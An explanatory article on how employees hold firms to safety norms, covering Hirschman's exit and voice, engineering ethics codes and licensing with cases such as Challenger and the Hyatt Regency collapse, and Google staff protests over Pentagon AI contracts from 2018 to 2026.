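# Employees as enforcers of safety norms inside firms

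## How can employees hold their own firm to safety norms?

Employees can press their firm to reduce the dangers its work creates for other people. An engineer may object to a design, decline to sign off a test, resign, or tell a regulator about a fault that managers have kept quiet. In doing so, the engineer defends a safety norm, a shared rule about what risk a firm may impose on others, whether or not a law requires it. Some safety norms appear in statutes and professional codes. Others exist only in the shared opinion of the people who do the work, and then the staff may be the only people able to enforce them.

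The idea has drawn particular attention in the technology industry, where firms often sell a product before legislators have written any rules for it. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that states gain power from large AI companies and so have an incentive to rely on them rather than constrain them, which is a political reason to expect that gap to last. Reis concludes that pressure from the researchers and engineers inside those companies must complement regulation. This is a position paper's argument, not a finding, but it explains why scholars look to staff.

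### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual framework comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state declines. His later essay *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes two active responses. Discontented members can leave and take their business elsewhere (exit), or they can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice). Hirschman wrote about customers and citizens as much as about workers, but the choice applies easily to employees. The journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025) writes that anyone unhappy at work must decide whether to complain to the boss or quit, and that the boss must decide how far to go in mollifying staff so that they stay.

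Hirschman originally assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving (exit), unless they feel loyalty, whereas complaining (voice) takes time, effort and sometimes money. After the protests over the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, he limited this reasoning to normal times. It fits employees badly in any case, because an engineer who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps unvested shares, while a customer who changes brands loses little. Unlike complaining, leaving a group ends a person's complicity in what it does, as Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short teaching summary of Hirschman's book, points out.

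Exit and voice, meaning leaving and speaking up, can work against each other. In Hirschman's examples of Nigerian railways and public schools, the customers who cared most about quality left, and they were the ones who would have complained most forcefully. The same can happen in a design office. If the five engineers most worried about a product resign, the firm bears the cost of replacing them once, and every later meeting about the product has five fewer objectors. But the possibility that employees will quit also gives their complaints much of their weight, because a manager who knows that nobody will quit can listen to a complaint and change nothing.

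Loyalty to an organisation makes dissatisfied members more likely to stay and argue, but it can also delay the argument. Hirschman thought that immigrants to the United States had given up so much to get there that they put off admitting any doubts, then pressed the country hard to live up to its image once the doubts became too strong. Something similar may be true of staff who joined a firm because recruiters promised them a chance to change the world, though this is an analogy that Hirschman did not test.

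### Refusal, whistleblowing and leaks

Hirschman's pair of exit and voice leaves out refusal, where an employee stays in the job but declines to do, sign or release a particular piece of work. Refusal keeps the objector inside the firm, with a salary and able to see what happens next, but managers can hand the task to a colleague. It therefore works best where the firm needs the consent of the people refusing. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls people in this position veto players, a political science term for a person or group whose agreement is needed for any change to the status quo. He suggests that American officials and company managers who wanted AI firms to do more military work may have thought that only their two groups had to agree, and then found that they needed the staff's agreement too.

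Employees can disclose a breach of safety norms to someone else, inside or outside the firm. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave the standard definition of whistleblowing in 1985: present or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. Under this definition, a report to the firm's own board can count, as can a report to a regulator. The reported conduct need not be illegal, which matters for safety norms, but the statutes that protect whistleblowers usually cover less.

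Leaking means passing inside information to outsiders without permission, usually to the press and anonymously. The information need not concern wrongdoing; it may be the design of an unreleased phone. An employee who anonymously sends a journalist evidence of a real danger is leaking, and is also whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition if publicity could move someone with the power to intervene. A regulator can ask a known whistleblower for further documents and explanations, whereas readers of a leak often cannot tell how complete it is.

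Objections that employees raise inside a firm can also become public. In *Employees as Regulators*, the legal scholar Jennifer Fan (2020) describes the usual course of an open letter in a technology firm, in which employees email it to executives and reporters obtain a copy. Some staff plan the order of escalation in advance. Fan cites a pledge in which 2,843 engineers, designers and other technology workers refused to build databases that the American government could use to target groups of people. They planned to blow the whistle, to protest and, as a last resort, to resign.

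### Why a firm may yield when it expects no fine

None of this explains why managers should listen. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a retrospective on Hirschman's book at fifty, observes that he wrote in an optimistic period and assumed that governments and firms would heed the people agitating for change. A firm that expects neither a fine nor a lawsuit needs some other reason, and cost supplies one. Belfield takes from labour economics a definition of bargaining power: a party has more of it the more a breakdown in talks would hurt the other side, and the better it could bear the breakdown itself. Staff can impose costs by resigning and by disclosing. A firm that weighs only money will give way when

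value of the project < (number leaving × cost of replacing each) + (chance of disclosure × loss if it happens)

The value of the project is what the firm would lose by dropping it. The other quantities are forecasts, so a threat matters only to the extent that managers believe it.

Fan cites a review of thirty case studies that put the average cost of replacing a worker at about a fifth of the worker's annual salary, with estimates of up to 213 percent for senior or executive positions. These figures are only a loose guide to what a firm loses when a specialist engineer leaves, because the range is wide and the highest estimates are for executives. They also leave out the effect on recruitment. Fan notes that a firm that dismisses an outspoken employee has to consider how future applicants will react.

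In a hypothetical case, a firm expects $60 million in profit from a product that some of its engineers consider unsafe. Managers think that 40 engineers would resign over it and that replacing them would cost $600,000 each, or $24 million in total. They also see a 20 percent chance that someone discloses the danger, which would cost the firm $150 million in lost customers, so the expected loss from disclosure is $30 million. The two amounts total $54 million, which is less than the expected profit, so the firm goes ahead. If managers expected 55 resignations instead of 40, the total would rise to $63 million and the firm would drop the product. It would also drop the product if they expected 40 resignations but a 25 percent chance of disclosure, because the total would be $61.5 million.

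If the product were instead worth $600 million and the disclosure figures stayed the same, more than 950 engineers would have to leave before the firm gave way. Staff pressure that is enough to stop a marginal project can therefore have little effect on a central one.

Employee pressure may still change how the firm carries out a central project. In the earlier example, managers would not cancel a product worth $60 million to avoid an expected loss of $54 million. But if three more months of testing would satisfy the engineers and cost $10 million, managers would pay for it to avoid that loss. Concessions of this kind should be more common than cancellations. Fan is referring to the cheapest of them when she writes that companies may find "town halls are cheaper than walkouts".

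Managers can also weaken employees' leverage. Retention bonuses reduce how many people leave, and training a second team makes each departure less disruptive. Secrecy and non-disclosure agreements make it less likely that anyone talks. These measures can interfere with one another. For example, a firm that dismisses its most vocal critic no longer hears that person's objections in meetings, but the critic then has less to lose by going to the press.

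The formula leaves out persuasion. An engineer who demonstrates that a part will fail shows managers, without threatening anyone, that the project is worth less than they thought. Belfield gives this route equal space. He treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts recognised as having knowledge that decision-makers need, and compares them with the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. On the account he follows, such experts have most influence when an issue is new and uncertain and when they have access to the decision-makers.

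### The conditions for staff pressure

Staff can act as a check on their firm only if

- they know what the firm is doing;
- they think it wrong;
- the firm would find them hard to replace; and
- they can act together, or safely alone.

Managers can limit what staff know by dividing a project so that each team sees only a fragment, or by hiding it from most of the workforce, as Google did with a censored search engine for China until the project came to light in 2018. Staff who know about a project will act against it only if they disapprove. Belfield reports a British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general. The survey is too small to be strong evidence, and it describes the late 2010s. Reis noted in 2025 that resistance among AI workers seemed to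 have lessened in recent years.

Scholars of the technology industry rely most on scarcity to explain when employees can hold their firm to safety norms. Fan bases her case on employees whom a company "cannot simply replace", and notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its 2018 annual report that its performance depended largely on highly skilled individuals, for whom competition was intense. Belfield agreed that such employees were scarce in 2020 but was less sure that they would remain so. Universities were training more specialists, and he thought that work might need less skill as it shifted from research to routine implementation, though demand could also grow as fast as supply. Scarcity matters much more when employees quit or refuse work than when they disclose information, because a technician whom the firm could replace in a week can still give a regulator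 the test results.

The evidence on whether employees can organise is mixed. Large groups usually find it harder to organise than small ones, but Fan observes that email and internal message boards have made it much easier for technology workers. Belfield, however, points to the lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people silent even after they have left. An employee acting alone needs a safe way to reach someone with authority. Van Loo (2026), in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, proposes that regulatory agencies build more confidential channels, so that a scientist or engineer whom managers have ignored can report a problem and keep working at the firm.

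### Employees as regulators

Lawyers use the term "private ordering" for systems of rules that private parties make, observe and often enforce by means outside the law. Scholars of corporate law had applied it to boards, managers and shareholders. In a legal article, Fan argues that it should also cover employees. Fan calls their activity "employee-initiated private ordering", which ranges from letters and shareholder proposals to walkouts and resignations.

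Fan's clearest case concerns terms of employment rather than safety. Google, like many technology firms, required staff to take complaints of sexual harassment to private arbitration instead of court. On 1 November 2018 more than 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct, and within days Google made arbitration optional for individual claims of harassment and assault. Facebook followed a day later, and Airbnb, eBay and Square soon after. She concedes that nobody can prove the walkout caused the change.

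Letters about whom a firm should serve were less successful in her account. Salesforce and Microsoft kept their contracts with American border and immigration agencies after 650 Salesforce employees and more than 300 Microsoft employees had signed letters of protest. The Microsoft contract was worth $19.4 million, a trivial sum for that company, so its managers were presumably protecting something more valuable, perhaps their standing with government customers or their freedom to choose clients without a staff vote.

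The main objection to employees acting as regulators is that nobody elected them. Fan raises it herself, asking whom these well-paid employees represent and allowing that society may only be "trading one group of elites for another". She replies that the organisers of the Google walkout consulted colleagues widely and took up the concerns of temporary workers and contractors, and that it is unclear who will speak out if skilled employees do not. Neither reply quite meets the objection, since contractors at Google are not the public. A better reply might be that nobody elected the managers either, and their decision would otherwise stand. But managers are accountable to shareholders and courts for their decisions, while an engineer who blocks a project by threatening to resign is not.

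Employees enforce whatever norms they hold, which may be stricter than the public's, looser, or just different. In 2018, Google employees who opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, were resisting work that an elected government had ordered. Engineers who believe a worse rival will win unless their firm hurries may push for less caution than the public would want. Fan, drawing on earlier work about social norms, accepts that the rules employees impose are not necessarily good or efficient.

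Van Loo avoids much of the difficulty by limiting his claim to existing laws. He wants what he calls core employees, such as pharmaceutical scientists and computer engineers, to help agencies enforce those laws. He thinks they are a more legitimate choice for the task than compliance officers, of whom the United States had about 384,000 in 2023. An employee who reports a breach of the law is enforcing a rule that public authorities made. Van Loo expects that some staff will also push their firms beyond the legal minimum, but he does not argue whether they should. Many of the norms at issue in new technology go beyond that minimum, because legislators have not yet decided what it should be.

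## Do engineering codes and licences let staff say no?

Professional societies have published codes of ethics for more than a century. For an employee under pressure, a code can turn a personal objection into a duty that every colleague shares. Whether managers must take notice depends on what happens to people who break the code, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it in most engineering jobs and nearly all computing jobs.

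### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, publishes the most detailed of the well-known codes. The July 2019 version requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to act as faithful agents of their employer, so it has rules for when the two duties conflict. If a manager overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must not complete, sign or seal plans that fall short of the applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

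The NSPE code prescribes refusal and whistleblowing, but it does not justify leaks to the press. Engineers may not reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorises it, and the code directs reports to professional bodies and public authorities. The duty to refuse also presupposes a standard that the work fails to meet. A structural engineer can point to the building regulation that a beam violates. An engineer with a well-founded worry about a new kind of machine may have no regulation to cite, but must still notify someone when overruled.

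IEEE, the international society for electrical and electronics engineers, has a much shorter code. Members agree to put public safety first and "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment", with no instruction about whom to tell. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, which binds managers who are members.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its current code in June 2018, the first revision since 1992. Under the code, computing professionals should report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The code also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. Professionals should keep information confidential unless it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, in which case they may disclose it only to appropriate authorities.

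Under the ACM's code, developers should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. Professionals should also treat their own ethical judgment as the final guide in deciding whether to accept an assignment. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the drafting group, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that programmers should ask whether to help with things that are bad for society, and that under the code the answer is no, "a thousand times". But the ACM ties its sanctions to membership, and a programmer can have a whole career without joining.

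### What gives a code force

A licence can help an engineer say no, because the law reserves some work for people who hold one. Each American state licenses professional engineers, generally after a degree, two examinations and several years of supervised work. Licensed engineers mark their drawings with a personal seal, and for many buildings, bridges and dams the authorities will not accept drawings without it. An unlicensed manager cannot get those drawings accepted unless an engineer agrees to seal them.

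State boards outside the firm can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence. Governors appoint most board members, according to *Squared* (2026), the statistical yearbook of NCEES, the national council to which the boards belong. Licensed engineers or surveyors hold 413 of the 623 seats and members of the public hold 97, so discipline comes largely from peers.

A licensing requirement makes an objector harder to replace. An engineer who will not seal a drawing can tell her manager that she would be risking her licence and her livelihood. A colleague asked to seal it instead would face the same risk. If no licence were required, the manager would only need to find someone less worried. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions*, a position statement last revised in November 2023, describes the aim as having someone in the decision chain with "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations".

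Swenty and Swenty (2023), in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions*, trace the first US engineering licensing law to Wyoming in 1907, where the state engineer was tired of receiving inaccurate survey maps. The American Society of Civil Engineers preferred self-regulation and helped to defeat licensing bills in four states between 1909 and 1911. Disasters, including the failure of the St Francis Dam in California in 1928 and a gas explosion in Texas in 1937, then changed legislators' minds. By 1950 every state had a licensing law.

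### The industrial exemption

In 1978, about 30 percent of roughly a million practising American engineers held a licence, and Swenty and Swenty report that most still work without one. The main reason is the industrial exemption in state law, which lets a firm's employees do engineering for it without a licence. Industrial companies began campaigning for exemptions in 1940 and were very successful. A writer in Design World points out that doctors and lawyers have no similar exemption.

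Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws of all 50 states, four territories and the District of Columbia as they stood in January 2023. All of them contained exemptions. The number per state ranged from 3 in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia and averaged 13.7.

Thirty-eight states exempted manufacturing engineers, 38 exempted people in defence, space or aerospace, and 36 exempted aircraft makers working under Federal Aviation Administration authority. Fifteen exempted research and development.

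The mechanical engineers' society defended the exemption in ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement by its public affairs arm that the chemical engineers' institute endorsed. The statement argues that a properly insured company with sound procedures has its own stake in safe products, and that without the exemption a firm operating in many states would have to collect licences for its engineers without making anyone safer. The argument is reasonable for a pump maker that would pay for every pump that burst. It is weaker where the harm could exceed what the firm can pay, or where managers give too little weight to a remote danger when a deadline is near.

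In 2018, gas explosions in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, killed one person and injured 21 others. The state then ended its exemption for engineering work done for gas companies, and the National Transportation Safety Board urged every state to require a licensed engineer's seal on utility drawings.

### BART, 1972

Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder were engineers on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco with automatic train control. They came to believe that the contractor was not testing the control system properly and that the system might be unsafe. Their memos to managers had no effect. Late in 1971 they took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who raised them with the other directors and the press. The board sided with its managers, and in March 1972 BART dismissed all three engineers.

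BART opened that September. Three weeks later, a faulty component in a train's control equipment made it speed up when it should have slowed. The train ran off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people. The accident confirmed the engineers' general worry about the system, though they had not predicted that particular fault.

The three engineers sued, and in 1975 IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief. It argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied term that the employer will not dismiss the engineer for trying in good faith to protect the public, as the profession's ethics require. If a court had accepted this, an ethics code not backed by a licence would have gained some legal force. But the engineers settled for a reported total of $75,000, and no judge ruled on the point. Their case was weakened because they had at first denied to their managers that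 they were Helix's source. IEEE's support came nearly three years after the dismissals, too late to affect how BART opened.

### The Hyatt Regency, 1981

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof and held up both walkways. The steel fabricator proposed replacing them with two sets of shorter rods, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. The change roughly doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway. Federal investigators found that even the original connections would have been much weaker than the city's building code required.

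Jack Gillum was the engineer of record, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer. Neither had made sure that anyone calculated whether the connections would hold. They argued that the fabricator customarily designed such details. Missouri's authorities rejected this argument, found gross negligence and revoked both men's licences. An appeal court upheld the decision in 1988.

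No engineer at the firm refused anything here, so the case cannot show that a licence protects an objector. It does show that an engineer who seals a drawing cannot pass responsibility for it to a subordinate or a contractor. Gillum was penalised even though prosecutors brought no criminal charges. The penalty came more than four years after the collapse, too late to protect the people in the lobby, but an engineer who knows of the case has a strong reason to ask for the calculation before sealing the next drawing, and a good answer for a client who complains about the delay.

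### Challenger, 1986

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, knew the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints grew stiff in the cold. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, he and his colleagues argued by teleconference against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

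NASA officials challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. During it, the general manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the managers recommended launch without polling the engineers again. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president in Utah, signed and faxed it. A booster joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

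Thiokol's managers later testified that the engineers' data were inconclusive. One joint had leaked hot gas on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to count against temperature as the cause. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident noted that nobody had looked at the whole record. All four flights at 63°F or below had shown O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers had the knowledge to make this comparison, and might have persuaded NASA to stop the launch if they had presented it.

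McDonald's refusal failed for a different reason. The launch needed a signature from Thiokol, and someone else there could provide it. Swenty and Swenty list industrial exemptions from licensing as a significant factor in the disaster, but they don't argue the point. A licence could have made Kilminster hesitate to sign, and McDonald had a standard to cite, since Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. But the appropriate authority for an overruled engineer to notify would have been NASA, which was already on the telephone and pressing for a launch, and no licensing board could have heard the matter overnight.

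### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The FAA has long relied on aircraft makers' employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing these delegates, called authorised representatives, stay on the company's payroll while they decide whether parts of an aircraft meet federal rules. On paper, they can withhold approval with the regulator's authority, which McDonald lacked.

In September 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee published its report on the aircraft. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the certification delegates who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegates who fear reporting pressure are a poor safeguard against it, although the survey measured only respondents' perceptions and does not show that any delegate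 approved a design against his or her judgment.

The committee also found that some delegates knew facts relevant to safety that did not reach the FAA. One was that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, activated wrongly. The safety analysis assumed about four seconds. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and strengthened its safety practices. In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for the company's supervisors to interfere with delegates' work for the FAA, which suggests that legislators thought the formal power to withhold approval had not been enough.

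### Does showing developers a code change their choices?

A code might still work without penalties, by reminding people of what they already believe. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

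Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, short descriptions of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers drew most of them from questions that programmers had posted online about matters such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and the responsibility to report. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid diesel emissions from inspectors. The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals.

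The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about fifty professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more on a single vignette, and the gap would have to be larger after correcting for multiple tests. In one vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics.

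McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do. Participants answered without pressure from a manager or a deadline, and without putting their income at risk. A questionnaire completed alone also could not show whether a code helps colleagues to act together, or gives a society such as IEEE grounds to support them in court. And because the ACM code is not tied to a licence, the null result does not show how developers would treat a code if breaking it could end their careers.

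Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories, and none of them was willing to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. This suggests that remembering a disaster may influence behaviour more than a list of principles does, but the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow such news may be more cautious to begin with. A remembered disaster also may not be enough. McNamara and colleagues note that some of Volkswagen's own engineers objected to managers but did not go to the authorities.

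### Should AI developers need a licence?

People generally need no licence to build AI systems. NCEES reports that 29,838 people sat the professional engineering examinations in the year to September 2025, and 26 of them took the one in computer engineering. NCEES began offering a software engineering examination in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

AI developers have no licence, but they do have voluntary codes such as the ACM's, their employment contracts, and their companies' safety policies. A company policy can be stricter than any code, and employees can cite it, but the company can also change it. Newer laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 statute on frontier models, place their main duties on the firm. An engineer who refuses to approve a model under such a law may be right about the firm's duty to the public, but has no personal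 licence at stake and no seal to withhold.

The case for licensing individual researchers rests on that gap. A researcher who must sign a safety assessment, and who could lose the right to practise for signing a false one, has a reason to refuse that managers cannot dismiss as temperament. The firm could not simply ask a more compliant colleague to sign, because that colleague would run the same risk. An overruled employee could also take the matter to an outside board. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that firms be licensed for the most capable models. Licensing firms would not by itself help staff refuse, because it would give the veto to a regulator and leave staff with no more power than before.

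One argument against licensing AI developers is that the field lacks agreed standards. Missouri could judge Gillum and Duncan against a building code that stated the required load in numbers. AI developers have many tests, but the profession has not agreed on a comparable figure at which a general-purpose model is safe enough to release. The ACM's council concluded in 1999 that licensing software engineers was premature and would not make software more reliable, and AI is a less settled field than software was then. Examinations would go out of date quickly and keep out capable people who lack the expected degree. A firm might also move the work to a country that required no licence. Because large teams build these models, it is harder to decide whose seal belongs on a model than on a set of drawings.

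These objections apply mostly to licensing everyone who writes AI code. A narrower rule would require one named, licensed person to sign the safety assessment before a firm released a powerful model. The Challenger launch shows that requiring a signature does little if another executive can sign instead, and Boeing's survey shows what can happen when the signatory's pay and promotion depend on the firm. The rule would therefore need to bar substitutes and give the signatory some protection from dismissal. Missing standards would limit what a board could punish, but it could still discipline someone who signed for a model without checking that the promised tests had taken place, much as Gillum and Duncan lost their licences because nobody had done the calculation.

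## When have staff protests changed what a technology firm did?

Software engineers can't block a project by withholding a professional seal, so those who object usually act together, through letters, walkouts and resignations. Google's staff have made nearly the same demand twice. In 2018 they opposed a Pentagon contract and the company let it lapse, but in 2026 Google signed another within hours of their letter opposing it.

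### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label people and objects in drone footage. Bob Work, then Deputy Defense Secretary, started it in April 2017. Google supplied software and technical help, but many of its employees learned of this only when word spread inside the company in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out people for killing.

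About 4,000 of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against military work. Google replied that the software only flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. It also said the software was open source, which meant the military could keep using it whatever Google did. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a staff meeting and later hosted debates with speakers on both sides.

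In May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Several complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. The protest seemed to have failed at that point, since Google was still defending the work and was a leading contender for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

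On 1 June Greene told employees that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. Common Dreams' *Following Worker Revolt, Google to End Drone Technology Contract with Pentagon* (2018) noted that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI work. A week later Google published its AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October Google withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract, which was worth up to $10 billion, saying the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some required certifications.

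Google staff asked the company to cancel its Maven contract immediately and ban military work. Google instead let the contract end on schedule and banned work on weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued working on Maven, so the protest changed Google's actions much more than the Pentagon's.

### The end of the weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it promised that nobody would use the laboratory's technology for military or surveillance purposes. By 2024 some DeepMind staff believed Google's cloud business was selling that technology to armed forces. About 200 of them, roughly 5 percent of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking its leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out in future. TIME obtained a copy. Months later, unnamed employees said they had received no meaningful response, according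 to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google said it complied with its principles and that its contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, six years and eight months after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon was running GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that used Google's Gemini chatbot.

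Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the laboratory, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that a list of forbidden uses binds a company in advance, whereas a promise to weigh benefits against harms lets it decide each case as it arises. He seems right about the difference, which matters to staff because they can show that a project breaks a ban, but can only disagree with a manager's judgement that the benefits outweigh the harms.

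### The classified contract, 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to drop those limits. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

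Turner had been trying since February to stop Google from accepting the same terms. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed the petition. In March, Dean, Turner and some other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body to oversee military work. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but according to Turner they never did. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson told Business Insider the company had been receptive to his ideas.

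More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work, arguing that Google could not otherwise be sure its AI would not contribute to serious harm. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. Google signed the contract the same day, 27 April, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and described it as an amendment to an existing agreement. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, listed Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

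Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say this statement does not legally bind the Pentagon. Google gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, reads the terms as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the government's way. In a memo, Google told staff it "proudly" works with the military. A spokesperson said in May that the company remained committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons and opposed to domestic mass surveillance.

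The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to an anonymous DeepMind researcher. Resignations followed over the next six months. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had left, whom Turner names as René Mayrhofer of Android platform security. Turner left in June. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, resigned in early October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful enough for classified military use.

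Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left later that month. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. Dean also left Google in the summer, but there is no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

None of this led Google to withdraw. According to Mint, the company has said that employees have dedicated channels for ethical concerns, that it prohibits retaliation, and that its agreements contain conditions on surveillance and weapons. The people who left think those conditions are weaker than the company claims.

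### Why the second protest failed

The price of the contracts does little to explain when protests succeeded. In 2018 Greene told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Reuters put the 2026 agreements at up to $200 million for each company, or about 0.05% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of around $400 billion. The agreement probably mattered more to Google for keeping its standing with a large customer than for the revenue. JEDI was worth far more on paper, but Amazon was the favourite, so Google gave up only a modest chance of winning it.

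In 2018, critics outside Google were already complaining that its rivals Microsoft and Amazon had similar contracts. By 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted the terms that Google's staff opposed, which let Google's managers present refusal as the unusual choice. It also left objectors with fewer companies to move to. Among the American frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, only Anthropic had publicly refused.

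Layoffs may have made ordinary engineers more cautious. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said in 2026 that cost-cutting across the industry had weakened employees and made organising harder. The fall in the share of Google's staff who signed fits her view. Nearly 5 percent signed in 2018. In 2026, when Google had almost 195,000 employees, 600 signatures were about 0.3 percent of the workforce and a thousand were about 0.5 percent.

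But job insecurity does not explain well why senior AI researchers failed, since rivals were competing to hire them. Some staff may also have declined to sign because they disagreed with the letter. Liguori said that colleagues broadly supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but argued much more about military work in general. Even Turner, who signed, thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong place to draw the line.

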